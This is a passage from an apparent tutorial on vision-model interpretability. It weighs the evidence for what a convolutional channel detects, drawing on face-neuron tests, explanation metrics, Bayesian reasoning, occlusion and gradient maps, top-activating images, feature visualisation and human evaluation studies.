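The reply shows that the test was unsuitable for a face channel, but it does not show that such a channel would pass a suitable test. A suitable test needs images labelled for faces. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) ran one in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, using a network that, unlike a convolutional network, did not share weights between positions. They had trained it without labels on 10 million frames from YouTube videos.

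They then tested every neuron in this network on 37,000 images, made up of 13,026 faces from a standard collection and random pictures from ImageNet. They tried 20 thresholds per neuron and kept the one that classified the most images correctly. The best neuron's accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 74% for the best of 100,000 simple linear filters and 64.8% for labelling every image "no face". When they removed the images with faces from the training data and retrained the network, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%. This is good evidence that the original neuron's advantage came from training on faces.

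Le and colleagues describe this neuron as a highly selective face detector, but its accuracy of 81.7% means about 6,770 errors, which could be misses or false alarms. If all were misses, the neuron detected only 48% of the faces, whereas if all were false alarms, it responded to every face and to 28% of the other pictures. The published histogram of activations suggests a mix of both, with most faces above zero and most other images below it.

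Some of the false alarms may also have been real faces. If 17% of the random ImageNet pictures contained faces, as in the ImageNet challenge, about 4,000 images counted as "no face" showed one. However, choosing the best neuron and threshold on the same images used for the final score tends to inflate it.

### Which score to use

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which of these scores can be trusted. It describes almost all existing methods as using a metric to compute a score from two lists of numbers. The first list holds the unit's activation on each image, and the second holds 1 for each image that shows the proposed concept and 0 for the others. The paper compares 18 metrics.

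Their introductory example has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A channel is active on the first three, so "pets" describes it exactly. The table gives the scores for four descriptions of this channel.

| Description | Precision | Hit rate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

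Overlap is the only one of the three measures that is highest for "pet" alone. Precision is equally high for "animal", because every image that activates the channel shows an animal, and the hit rate is equally high for "dog" and "cat", because the channel activates on every image of either.

Oikarinen and colleagues' paper uses different names for two of these columns because it treats the channel's activity as the truth and the description as a prediction of it. They use "recall" for what we call precision here, and "precision" for the hit rate. Zhou's group and Gale's group use "precision" as we do here.

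To generalise the example, Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of a unit's correct labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test makes it too broad by doubling the number of labels, with the new ones placed on random images. The score should fall in both tests. A metric passed if its score fell by a small minimum amount for more than 90% of units in each test, both in real networks and in simulations.

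Applied to the invented face channel, with its 500 faces among 10,000 images, the tests give:

| Labels | Hit rate | Precision | Informedness | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Half deleted | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 500 added at random | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Adding 500 wrong labels slightly raises precision, because a few of them are given to images that happened to activate the channel. In the real networks that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, precision did not fall for any unit in the extra-labels test. Judging a channel by its top images measures precision, which remains popular because only the active images need labels.

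Removing half the labels barely changes informedness, and changes it even less for rarer concepts. For a perfect Monarch detector in Gale's dataset, it would fall by less than 0.001. Oikarinen and colleagues don't list informedness, but "inverse balanced accuracy", which failed their missing-labels test, equals (informedness + 1)/2. Informedness therefore barely differs between a correct description of a rare concept and one that is too narrow. The plain difference between mean activations, which is closely related to the class selectivity index, failed the same test.

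Five metrics passed both tests:

- Overlap (IoU).
- The F1 score, which equals 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap) and so always ranks descriptions in the same order as overlap. It is 0.73 for our invented channel.
- Correlation between activations and labels, which needs no threshold because it uses the activations themselves.
- Cosine similarity, which is like correlation but without first subtracting the averages. Adding a constant to every activation therefore changes it, which Oikarinen and colleagues see as a reason for caution.
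- AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. The version that passed varies the cut-off for the label. The version that varies the cut-off for the activation was borderline.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on units whose correct descriptions are already known, mostly in output layers. They measured how consistently each metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84 and overlap at 0.81. Precision scored 0.67. They warn that hidden units may behave differently, so this ranking is less certain than the results of the sanity checks. *NeuronScope* (2026) also uses correlation for language models, scoring descriptions by comparing predicted with actual activations on held-out text.

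A good metric must pass the two checks, but passing them is not enough. The checks also don't set a minimum score. Network Dissection uses overlap, which passes both, yet it accepts channels that score as low as 0.04. Every score is an estimate from a limited set of images, and *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives formal guarantees for when a description chosen by such a score can be trusted.

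The choice of metric affects whether a lion's face should count for channel 151. Suppose that 250 of the 9,500 images without a human face show an animal's face, and that our invented channel is active on 200 of those. If we relabel the 250 images as faces, the channel is active on 650 of 750 faces, and 85 false alarms remain. Precision rises from 61% to 88% and overlap from 0.57 to 0.78, while informedness falls slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86.

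Informedness would thus be slightly higher for "human faces", while precision and overlap would be higher for "faces of people and animals". Precision alone would be a poor reason to choose the broader description, since it never falls as a description gets broader and reaches 100% for "any picture at all". Overlap can fall, and would be only 0.07 for "any picture at all", so its rise to 0.78 is evidence for including the animals.

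## How much one image can tell

Suppose we show the network one portrait, a woman in front of a plain, slightly blurred wall, and channel 151's map is black except for a patch over her face. A face detector would produce this map, but so would channels that detect other things in the same place:

- Skin colour. The face may be the only large area of bare skin in the picture.
- A round or oval shape. Such a channel might also respond to balls and clocks.
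- Eyes. The map is so coarse that a response to the eyes and a response to the whole face can land in the same few cells.
- Hair against a background, meaning the edge where dark hair meets a pale wall.
- A head on shoulders. The receptive field of a cell over the face can reach down to the shoulders.
- The sharpest object in the frame. If the wall is out of focus, a channel for fine detail will be active on the face and dark elsewhere.

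Each of these is a rival explanation, another property that would produce the same response on the images seen so far. Some channels probably do detect such properties. Yosinski and colleagues report that conv5 also has detectors for shoulders.

In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained an AlexNet after removing the images in which they found human, other primate or cartoon faces. Two of its conv5 channels still responded more strongly to photographs of human faces than to any of 204 kinds of object. Those channels must have learned from something else, possibly the faces of cats and dogs, which the researchers did not screen out. A single portrait would not show how weak their preference was. On average they responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next-best category, compared with 3.63 times for face-selective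 channels in a normally trained AlexNet.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with "face cells", neurons in the monkey brain that respond more to faces than to other things. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, recorded from such neurons in two macaques. When the monkeys saw single objects, the neurons responded most to faces. But in photographs edited to show the same non-face object twice, once above a body and once elsewhere, one group of these neurons responded more to the object above the body.

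In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) showed eight macaques 100 pictures of objects in which people see a face, and 100 of similar objects in which they don't. Face cells responded more strongly to the first group, even after the researchers cut each picture into quarters and shuffled the quarters, which made the faces harder for people to see. The difference came mainly from the quarters with the "eyes".

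Results from monkey neurons show that a unit can strongly prefer faces on many test images and still respond to shoulders or eyes without a face. These results don't establish what channel 151 detects.

### Bayes' rule applied to one portrait

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation once we have made an observation:

P(explanation | patch) = P(explanation) × P(patch | explanation) / P(patch)

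P(explanation) is the prior, the probability we gave the explanation before seeing the map. P(patch | explanation) is the chance of a patch on the face, and nowhere else, if the explanation is true. P(patch) is the overall chance of such a patch. To get it, we multiply each explanation's prior by the chance of the patch under that explanation, then add up the results. The probability on the left is the posterior.

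The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for channel 151. To keep the example short, the table includes only two of the rivals and counts everything else as "unrelated".

| The channel detects | Prior | Chance of the patch | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1% | 0.9 | 0.0090 | 20% |
| Skin | 1% | 0.8 | 0.0080 | 18% |
| Head and shoulders | 1% | 0.9 | 0.0090 | 20% |
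| Something unrelated | 97% | 0.02 | 0.0194 | 43% |

The third column of numbers adds up to 0.0454, and dividing each entry by that total gives the posterior. The portrait makes "faces" about twenty times as probable as before, but still only 20% likely. The most probable entry is that the channel detects something unrelated.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observation under one explanation divided by its chance under another. For faces against something unrelated, it is 0.9/0.02 = 45, so the portrait is strong evidence that the channel has something to do with faces, skin or heads. The ratio is only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, for faces against skin, and 1 for faces against head and shoulders, so the portrait barely helps distinguish these three explanations.

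This limits how much any single portrait can show. The 0.02 is a guess, and if 10% of unrelated channels lit up on the face, the posterior for "faces" would be only 7%. But even if no unrelated channel lit up, the posterior would be 0.0090/0.0260, or about 35%, because the two rival explanations would remain. Adding eyes, round shapes and the others as separate explanations would lower it further.

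We can roughly check the priors against Xu and colleagues' results. In a normally trained AlexNet, they found four conv5 channels out of 256, or 1.6%, that responded more strongly to faces than to every object category tested. They had removed pictures with human faces from the object categories, so those categories probably contained few heads and little skin, and a skin channel or a head-and-shoulders channel could have been among the four. If we divide the 1.6% equally among our three explanations, each gets a prior of about 0.5%, and the posterior for "faces" falls to 14%. But their strict criterion could have missed weaker face channels, so a prior of 1% is not unreasonable.

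### Scanning 256 channels

The calculation assumes we chose channel 151 before looking at its map. A user of the Deep Visualization Toolbox is more likely to look over all 256 maps, notice one with a patch on the face and click on it.

With our illustrative numbers, about 248 of the channels detect something unrelated. If each has a 2% chance of lighting up on the face, we would expect about five to do so. Assuming the channels behave independently, the probability that none does is less than 1%. We should therefore expect to find a channel with a patch on the face even in a layer that has no face detector.

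A well-known neuroscience experiment from 2009, described in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), demonstrated the same effect. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for their number, so some seemed predictive by chance. *Dead Salmons* reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlate with whether the sentence is positive or negative.

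The usual correction uses a stricter threshold for each test when there are many. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 256 channels and an acceptable rate of 5%, a patch would count only if an unrelated channel had less than a 0.02% chance of producing it. Our patch has a 2% chance, so no channel passes, including any real face detectors. This correctly reflects that one portrait is weak evidence, but it doesn't measure how probable the explanations are.

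A prior for each channel already takes the scanning into account. Among the 256 channels, we would expect patches from about 2.3 face channels, 2.0 skin channels, 2.3 head-and-shoulders channels and 5.0 unrelated ones, or 11.6 in total. The face channels make up 20% of these, which is the posterior we calculated for a single channel. With twice as many channels, all the counts would double and the share would still be 20%.

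Using a prior for the whole layer would be a mistake. If each of the 256 channels has a 1% chance of being a face detector, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them is. But the channel we noticed may not be that one, because about eleven others would have been active in the same place.

Scanning also affects which label we choose. If the patch had fallen on a necktie, we would have called the channel a tie detector, and the portrait would have fitted that label just as well. An image that suggested a label can't be an independent test of it. If we applied Bayes' rule to the same portrait again, with the posteriors as the new priors, "something unrelated" would drop from 43% to 2% and "faces" would rise to 35%, although we would have learned nothing new. Using the next frame of the same webcam video would be nearly as bad, because it is almost the same picture.

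As a further control, *Dead Salmons* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. Here, we could count how many of that network's channels activate on the portrait's face. We would need to choose the threshold carefully, because about half the values in a random network are above zero. We may well find some such channels, since *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports face-selective units in an untrained AlexNet. Its test images were greyscale, so skin colour can't explain the selectivity.

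But neither this control nor a correction for scanning would show whether a channel detects faces, skin, or heads on shoulders. A trained skin channel would outperform a random network as easily as a face channel would. *Dead Salmons* treats this as a deeper problem than chance findings and calls it non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well.

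### What one image proves and what it refutes

The portrait shows that channel 151 can respond to something in the region its bright cells depend on. The response isn't random noise, because we get the same values if we run the same file through the trained network again. If the portrait contains no text, we also know that the channel doesn't respond only to text.

One image can refute a universal claim about a channel but can't prove one. "This channel responds only to faces" is a claim about every picture without a face, so a single clear response to a flower refutes it, while a thousand responses to portraits would not prove it. The response to the blanket refuted the claim that channel 2 responds only to dog faces. Similarly, one missed face refutes "responds to every face". One image can, however, prove a claim about what a channel can do. A single response to a cat is enough to show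 that channel 151 can respond to cats, though no number of cats without a response could show that it can't.

The counterexample has to be clear, though. The activation should be well above the threshold, not just above zero, and someone should check the background for small faces.

A claim about rates is harder to refute. If a channel has a false-alarm rate of 3%, we should expect it to respond to a picture without a face sooner or later. One such response to a randomly chosen picture is some evidence of a higher rate, since it would be about three times as likely if the true rate were 10%, but it is compatible with both rates. Hardly anyone needs the universal claim to be true, and none of the units Gale and colleagues tested was free of errors. For most channels, the useful question is therefore how often they make errors, which we can't determine from one image.

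Failed attempts to refute a claim also count in its favour, provided they could have succeeded. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* answers the complaint that face cells have been tested on too narrow a range of things by citing several studies that looked for other features that could explain the cells' responses. These studies used textures, gratings, food and models of snakes and spiders, and got virtually no response, which is good evidence against those particular alternatives. But Arcaro and colleagues found that non-face objects activated their neurons only when placed above a body. Those neurons could have seemed to respond only to faces in all the earlier tests if the objects appeared on their own.

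### Maps of the pixels that mattered

We can learn more from an image by covering parts of it to see which pixels a channel's activation depends on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded, at each position, the total activation of the layer-5 channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the activation fell when the square covered the dog's face. In another photograph, with several objects, the strongest channel responded to the people's faces, although the network's classification depended mainly on the dog.

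If covering the wall or the shoulders in our portrait didn't change the channel's activation, we could rule out the wall and would have less reason to think the channel detects a head and shoulders. But a square that covers the face also covers the skin, the eyes and the oval outline. A smaller square over the eyes might show that they matter in this picture, but a channel that detects whole faces could depend on them too.

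An occlusion map can also miss a cause when either of two things is enough to produce the response. The neurons Arcaro and colleagues studied responded about equally to a face with and without a body below it, so covering the body in an ordinary portrait would have made no visible difference. Yet when something hid the face, the neurons still responded to the place above the body where the face should have been. *Dead Salmons* calls this overdetermination and says it mainly affects methods that intervene in a system.

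A gradient map is quicker to compute. It shows how much a very small change in each pixel would change the activation, and is computed by passing a signal backwards through the network from the chosen activation to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) explains that Zeiler and Fergus's method for drawing what caused an activation, which the Toolbox also uses, differs from this calculation only at the rectifiers.

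Suppose a rectifier receives the values 3, −2 and 1 in the forward pass and the signals −4, 5 and 6 in the backward pass. The gradient keeps signals where the forward value was positive, giving −4, 0 and 6. Zeiler and Fergus's method keeps signals that are themselves positive, giving 0, 5 and 6. Guided backpropagation keeps only signals that meet both conditions, giving 0, 0 and 6.

This small difference has a large effect on the pictures. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, applied all three methods to a photograph of a tabby cat in VGG-16. The gradient maps were noisy but changed greatly with the choice of output. The other two methods gave much clearer pictures, which stayed nearly the same for every output. Nie and colleagues also proved that in a simple random network with enough filters, guided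 backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image. Pooling layers like AlexNet's make Zeiler and Fergus's method behave similarly.

So when the Toolbox draws a recognisable face for channel 151, it may be partly copying a face in the receptive field. But copying can't be the whole explanation. For one layer-5 channel, Zeiler and Fergus found that the nine top patches seemed to have little in common, while the reconstructions showed mainly the grass in the background. A plain copy would have included the objects in front. They needed all nine pictures, though, to see that grass was the common element.

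Even a perfect map of this kind would show only which part of the image mattered. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) criticises such methods in general for leaving people to guess what the model detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives an example in which all the maps mark a bird's head, but none shows what about the head was important.

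The maps may also influence the guess. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw maps of the important pixels explained the network's answers by mentioning parts such as legs and tails more often, and colour and background less often. If the same holds for channels, a map highlighting the woman's face would make viewers more likely to guess "face" or "eyes" and less likely to guess skin colour, although the pixels are the same.

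A map of one image also cannot show what the channel would respond to in others. *Locality Guided Neural Networks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warns that maps tied to example images may show only part of what a neuron detects. For channel 2, a map made from a photograph of a dog would not show that the channel responds to flowers.

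## Images picked or made to excite the channel

To decide what a channel detects, researchers often use two of the Deep Visualization Toolbox's displays, the nine images that activate the channel most and the synthetic images. Feature visualisation makes the synthetic images by starting from random pixels and repeatedly changing them to strengthen the channel's response. Yosinski and colleagues call this method network-centric because it needs only the network, and they call the use of top-activating images dataset-centric because it also needs photographs.

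### Nine photographs out of 1.3 million

The nine images that activate a channel most strongly are the top 0.0007% of the 1.3 million in the training set. If channel 151 responded to every human face in ImageNet, about 220,000 images would activate it, and the display would contain one in 25,000 of them. Those nine may look quite unlike an ordinary image that activates the channel.

A made-up example shows how misleading this selection can be. Suppose a channel's responses to 10,000 photographs of dogs and 10,000 of flowers each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 5 for dogs and 4 for flowers. A randomly chosen flower excites the channel more than a randomly chosen dog about 24% of the time, so the channel is a poor dog detector. But we would expect about ten dogs and only 0.2 flowers to score above 8.1, because that score is 3.1 standard deviations above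 the dog average and 4.1 above the flower average. The nine images that excite the channel most will therefore usually all be dogs.

A larger dataset makes the top images look purer, although the channel stays the same. With only 100 dogs and 100 flowers, about one of the top ten would be a flower. Channel 2 may be a real example, given its dog faces and its response to the flowers on the blanket.

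### Random mixtures with coherent top images

Even if the top images are incomplete, it seems natural to think that nine pictures with a common theme must at least show that the channel has learned that theme. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a reason to doubt this. They ranked images the network had not trained on by the activation of a single unit and looked at the top ones. Then they did the same for random mixtures of all the units in the layer. A mixture's score for an image x is

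score(x) = v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + … + vₙaₙ(x)

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the layer's n units and v₁ to vₙ are random weights. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. If we think of the activations as coordinates, each image is a point in a space with n dimensions, a unit is one of the axes, and a mixture is some other direction. Researchers therefore call these mixtures random directions.

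In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top ImageNet validation images for random directions also seemed to belong together, much as those for single units did. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units in the later layers have no special meaning, and that the information is in the space of activations as a whole.

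Even if nobody trained a mixture of channels to detect anything, its top images can be coherent. For example, suppose a layer has two channels, A and B, and photographs of the same kind of thing produce nearly the same activations.

| Photographs | A | B | 0.6 × A + 0.8 × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Flowers | 1 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Buses | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |

The top images are all dogs for A, all flowers for B and all buses for the mixture. Different weights in the mixture would change which kind came top, but the top images would still all be of one kind unless two kinds tied. This is because similar photographs have similar activations, so the images furthest along any direction tend to lie close together. If we removed the buses from the dataset, the mixture's top images would all be flowers, even with the same network and weights.

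Coherent top images don't show that a channel is a detector. A rule that uses only top images, such as Zhou's 75% test, might pass some random mixtures.

However, Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion about single units goes further than their evidence, because they compared the images by eye and give no scores. Bau's group found detectors for far fewer concepts among random mixtures of conv5's channels than among the channels themselves. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* also reports that, for most of the concepts it illustrates, the best single channel matched the concept better than the best mixture did. Single channels in conv5 therefore do seem to have some special meaning, but showing this required labels across a whole dataset.

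### The interpretability illusion of 2021

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a unit's apparent meaning can change with the dataset. They ran four text datasets, 624,712 sentences in all, through the language model BERT and looked at the ten sentences with the highest values for a given neuron in its last layer.

The main example is neuron 221. The Quora questions that activated it most asked what a particular song means. The top Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, somebody took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear and convincing label for the neuron.

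To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets for neurons and 82% of the 33 sets for random directions, but in only 14% of 29 sets drawn at random. So the top sentences did have something in common, for random directions as much as for neurons. Each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections.

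Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, the annotators may sometimes have been wrong. Second, similar sentences have similar activations in BERT, as in our table. Third, each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, so a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its activations, and switching from Quora to Wikipedia is rather like removing the buses.

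Comparing the activation values would expose some of these illusions. The ranges of the top ten values overlapped for only 38% of the pairs of collections, counted over all neurons. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other. A pattern that appears only at much lower values is less likely to be what the neuron detects.

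Some meaning carries over between the novels and the Wikipedia passages. In 13.4% of neuron-word pairs in the novels, and 11.3% in the Wikipedia passages, the word became steadily more common as the neuron's activation rose. If the two results were unrelated, about 1.5% of pairs would show this pattern in both. In fact, 3.0% did, which is twice as many but still a small share.

These figures come from a language model and may not hold for conv5. But ImageNet is also a particular selection of images, and its labels include many breeds of dog. If Yosinski and colleagues had taken channel 2's top nine images from photographs of gardens, they might have called it a flower detector.

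Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a later study of language models, used text from a deliberately varied collection for a similar reason. It argues that consistent behaviour means more when the examples come from different sources, but concedes that the illusion could remain if a neuron's strongest activations all come from one kind of text.

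### How a program makes an image for a channel

Feature visualisation avoids the choice of dataset by making the image from scratch. Yosinski and colleagues repeat one step many times:

x ← r(x + η × ∂a/∂x)

Here x is the current image, a is the channel's activation, and ∂a/∂x is the gradient that a gradient map shows. The program changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and η sets the size of the change. The regulariser r then makes the image slightly more like a natural one.

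The filter from the rectifier example, with weights −1, 1 and −1, shows why r is necessary. While the filter is active, its gradient equals its weights. Starting from the pixels 0, 0.5, 0, which give an activation of 0.5, a step with η = 0.1 leads to −0.1, 0.6, −0.1 and an activation of 0.8. (Pixels can be negative because the average image is subtracted from each image before it enters the network.) Every further step adds 0.3 to the activation, and the pixel values grow without limit.

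Now let the regulariser r multiply every pixel by 0.9 after each step. The pixels settle at −0.9, 0.9, −0.9, because each step takes them to −1, 1, −1 and r shrinks them back. The result is a bright pixel between two dark ones, which is what this filter detects.

In a deep network, leaving out the regulariser has worse effects. The program finds what Yosinski and colleagues call "hacks", such as extreme pixel values and fine repeated patterns, which excite the channel but look like nothing in particular. They use four regularisers against this:

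- Decay, the shrinking of all pixel values in our example.
- A slight blur every few steps, which removes fine patterns.
- Setting pixels with small values to zero, so that the background stays empty.
- Setting to zero the pixels that contribute little to the activation, which the program estimates by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient.

They tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the resulting images, and kept four combinations that gave different styles of recognisable picture.

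Synthetic images look realistic partly because people chose settings that made them look that way, so their realism is poor evidence that the channel responds to realistic objects. But blurring an image and shrinking its pixel values add no information about faces, so if a face emerges from random pixels, its structure must have come from the network's weights.

### One image and one facet

The program starts from an image and makes small changes that raise the channel's activation, and it can stop at an image that no small change improves. Suppose a channel's activation equals the stronger of its response to dogs and its response to flowers. Once the image looks slightly more like a dog than a flower, only changes that make it more doglike raise the activation, so the final image contains no flower. If the channel adds the two responses instead, the program can raise the activation by increasing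 both, and may produce a mixture that no photograph resembles.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call the different kinds of image that excite a unit its facets. AlexNet's output unit for "grocery store", for example, has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront across a car park. If a generated image shows one facet, starting again from different random pixels may not reveal the others, because earlier work they cite found that such runs usually end in the same image. The paper's supplement reports that for some units in the fully connected layers, the runs kept producing the same hybrid, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub.

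They remedy this by starting from photographs. For an output unit, they take the roughly 1,300 training images of its class and record the 4,096 activations in layer fc7 for each. They reduce these to two coordinates, so that similar images lie close together, and divide the images into ten clusters. They then average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and use the blurred result as a starting image. For "bell pepper", this produced separate pictures of a single red pepper, several yellow ones and green ones on the plant.

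For each hidden unit, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 images that excited it most out of 50,000 validation images. This top 2% is about 3,000 times as large a share as nine out of 1.3 million, so it is much more likely to include a weaker facet such as channel 2's flowers. They found no noticeable facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the facets differed increasingly, first in rotation and colour and later in the kind of object.

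With this method, synthetic images lose some of the independence from datasets that made them attractive. If none of the 1,000 images shows a flower, no starting image will show one. The researchers also choose the number of clusters, so a channel that responded only to human faces seen from the front would still get ten pictures, and someone would have to judge whether the differences between them mattered.

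Another approach generates several images together, using a regulariser that rewards differences between them. It needs no photographs, but some of those differences may be due only to the regulariser.

### Whether the network treats synthetic images like photographs

Even a complete set of synthetic images would be a poor guide if the network processed them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this with GoogLeNet's output units, whose classes we know. They checked, for example, whether a synthetic image for "crocodile" activates the same units throughout the network as photographs of crocodiles do.

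For each layer, they ranked the units by activation and measured how similar the rankings were for synthetic images and photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored roughly 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, where a synthetic crocodile resembled photographs of crocodiles no more than photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

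This suggests that a synthetic image can produce a high activation through different processing in the network's layers than a photograph does. The evidence is indirect for channel 151 because the study used images made for output units. For a channel in the middle of a network, there are fewer layers in which the processing can differ, and nobody knows in advance which photographs should count as the channel's class.

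Geirhos and colleagues also looked for silent channels, which stay at zero on every image in ImageNet's training set. They found 156 in ResNet-50, about 0.7% of its channels, and none in GoogLeNet. The synthetic images for silent channels looked just like those for other channels, so a detailed synthetic image doesn't show that any photograph in the training set activates the channel. This problem can't affect channel 151, which we know responds to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone who controls a network can alter it to make its visualisations misleading.

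Suppose we know which images excite a unit most and least, and the activation for each, and we want to predict the activation for a new image. If we always guess the midpoint between the two activations, we can't be wrong by more than half the difference between them. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without strong assumptions about the unit, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

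Suppose a unit has a single input between 0 and 1, and its activation is 0 when the input is 0 and 1 when the input is 1. The activation could rise steeply at the start and then stay almost level, or stay near 0 and rise steeply at the end. Both curves have the same lowest and highest points, but at an input of 0.5 the first is near 1 and the second is near 0. Knowing that the activation never falls as the input increases doesn't help to tell them apart, since that is true of both.

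The proof covers neural networks in general and even much simpler functions. It also shows that we can't guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a new image's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. Of the cases studied, only trivial ones, such as a straight-line function of one input, allow full guarantees. If we know that the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, we can sometimes answer the easier question.

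The same reasoning applies to nine photographs, which also fix the activation only at a few points. But a result about guarantees covers every possible function, including very strange ones. Units in trained networks may be more predictable, and experiments are needed to find out whether people can predict them. Geirhos and colleagues say that their findings don't make feature visualisation a dead end.

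### What viewers learn from the displays

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such experiments on channels in the middle of a network. They used GoogLeNet and a newer method of feature visualisation. A viewer saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that barely activate it, either photographs or synthetic images. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range. The viewer had to pick the one that activates the channel strongly, which a guess would get right 50% of the time.

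Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square to reduce the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. After seeing nine reference images, viewers had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

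The table shows the share of correct answers in both studies. Where a paper reports two slightly different figures for the same result, the table includes both.

| Task | Photographs as references | Synthetic references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak photograph, 18 references, 10 viewers | 92% | 82% | close to 50% |
| The same, 23 other viewers | 91% | 72% | – |
| Strong or weak photograph, 1 reference, 23 viewers | 73% | 64–65% | – |
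| Which covered copy, 9 references, 50 viewers per condition | 67% | 67–68% | 60% |

In the first task, both displays clearly helped. Viewers did better with the photographs, which surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included them only as a baseline. Viewers also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. People with experience of such networks did no better than others, and results did not differ significantly between channels the researchers had picked at random and those they had picked because their visualisations looked clear.

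The photographs had an advantage because the new images were also photographs, drawn from the same extremes of activation. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually want to know how a network behaves on natural images, which seems fair.

Viewers can score 92% without knowing what the channels detect. If the nine references show faces and one of the two new photographs shows a face, a viewer who thinks the channel detects skin will pick the same correct photograph as one who thinks it detects faces. With a single reference, the score was 73%. If viewers guess correctly half the time when they don't know the answer, they knew which photograph to pick in 84% of trials with nine references and 46% with one.

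The covering task comes closer to separating such rival explanations. A viewer who knows that a channel responds to the dog's head should realise that covering the legs matters less. Viewers did no better with synthetic images than with photographs, and either kind raised the score only about seven points above having no references. Proponents of synthetic images had expected them to help because they could in principle show just the part that excites the channel, whereas in photographs a dog's eyes nearly always come with the rest of its face. Two of the researchers took the test and scored between 68% and 73% with references, so a lack of effort by the viewers can't explain the result.

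A simple rule that ignores the channel and chooses the copy in which the main object is less hidden scored 63%. The squares were also large enough for one to cover the whole 76-pixel face in our earlier example, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that people could tell an eye channel from a face channel.

The group returned to the easier task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), comparing nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, some of them trained on 400 million images. They collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units. With photographs as references, viewers were right about 80% of the time for every network, and no network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Photographs helped more than synthetic images throughout.

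A harder version of the test, run on two of the networks, used less extreme new photographs. Viewers saw an image from around the 99th percentile, which activates a unit more than about 99% of images do, instead of the one that activates it most. Scores fell sharply with photographs as references and nearly to 50% with synthetic ones. With photographs, they fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that viewers understood well in the easy version were not always easy to understand in the harder one.

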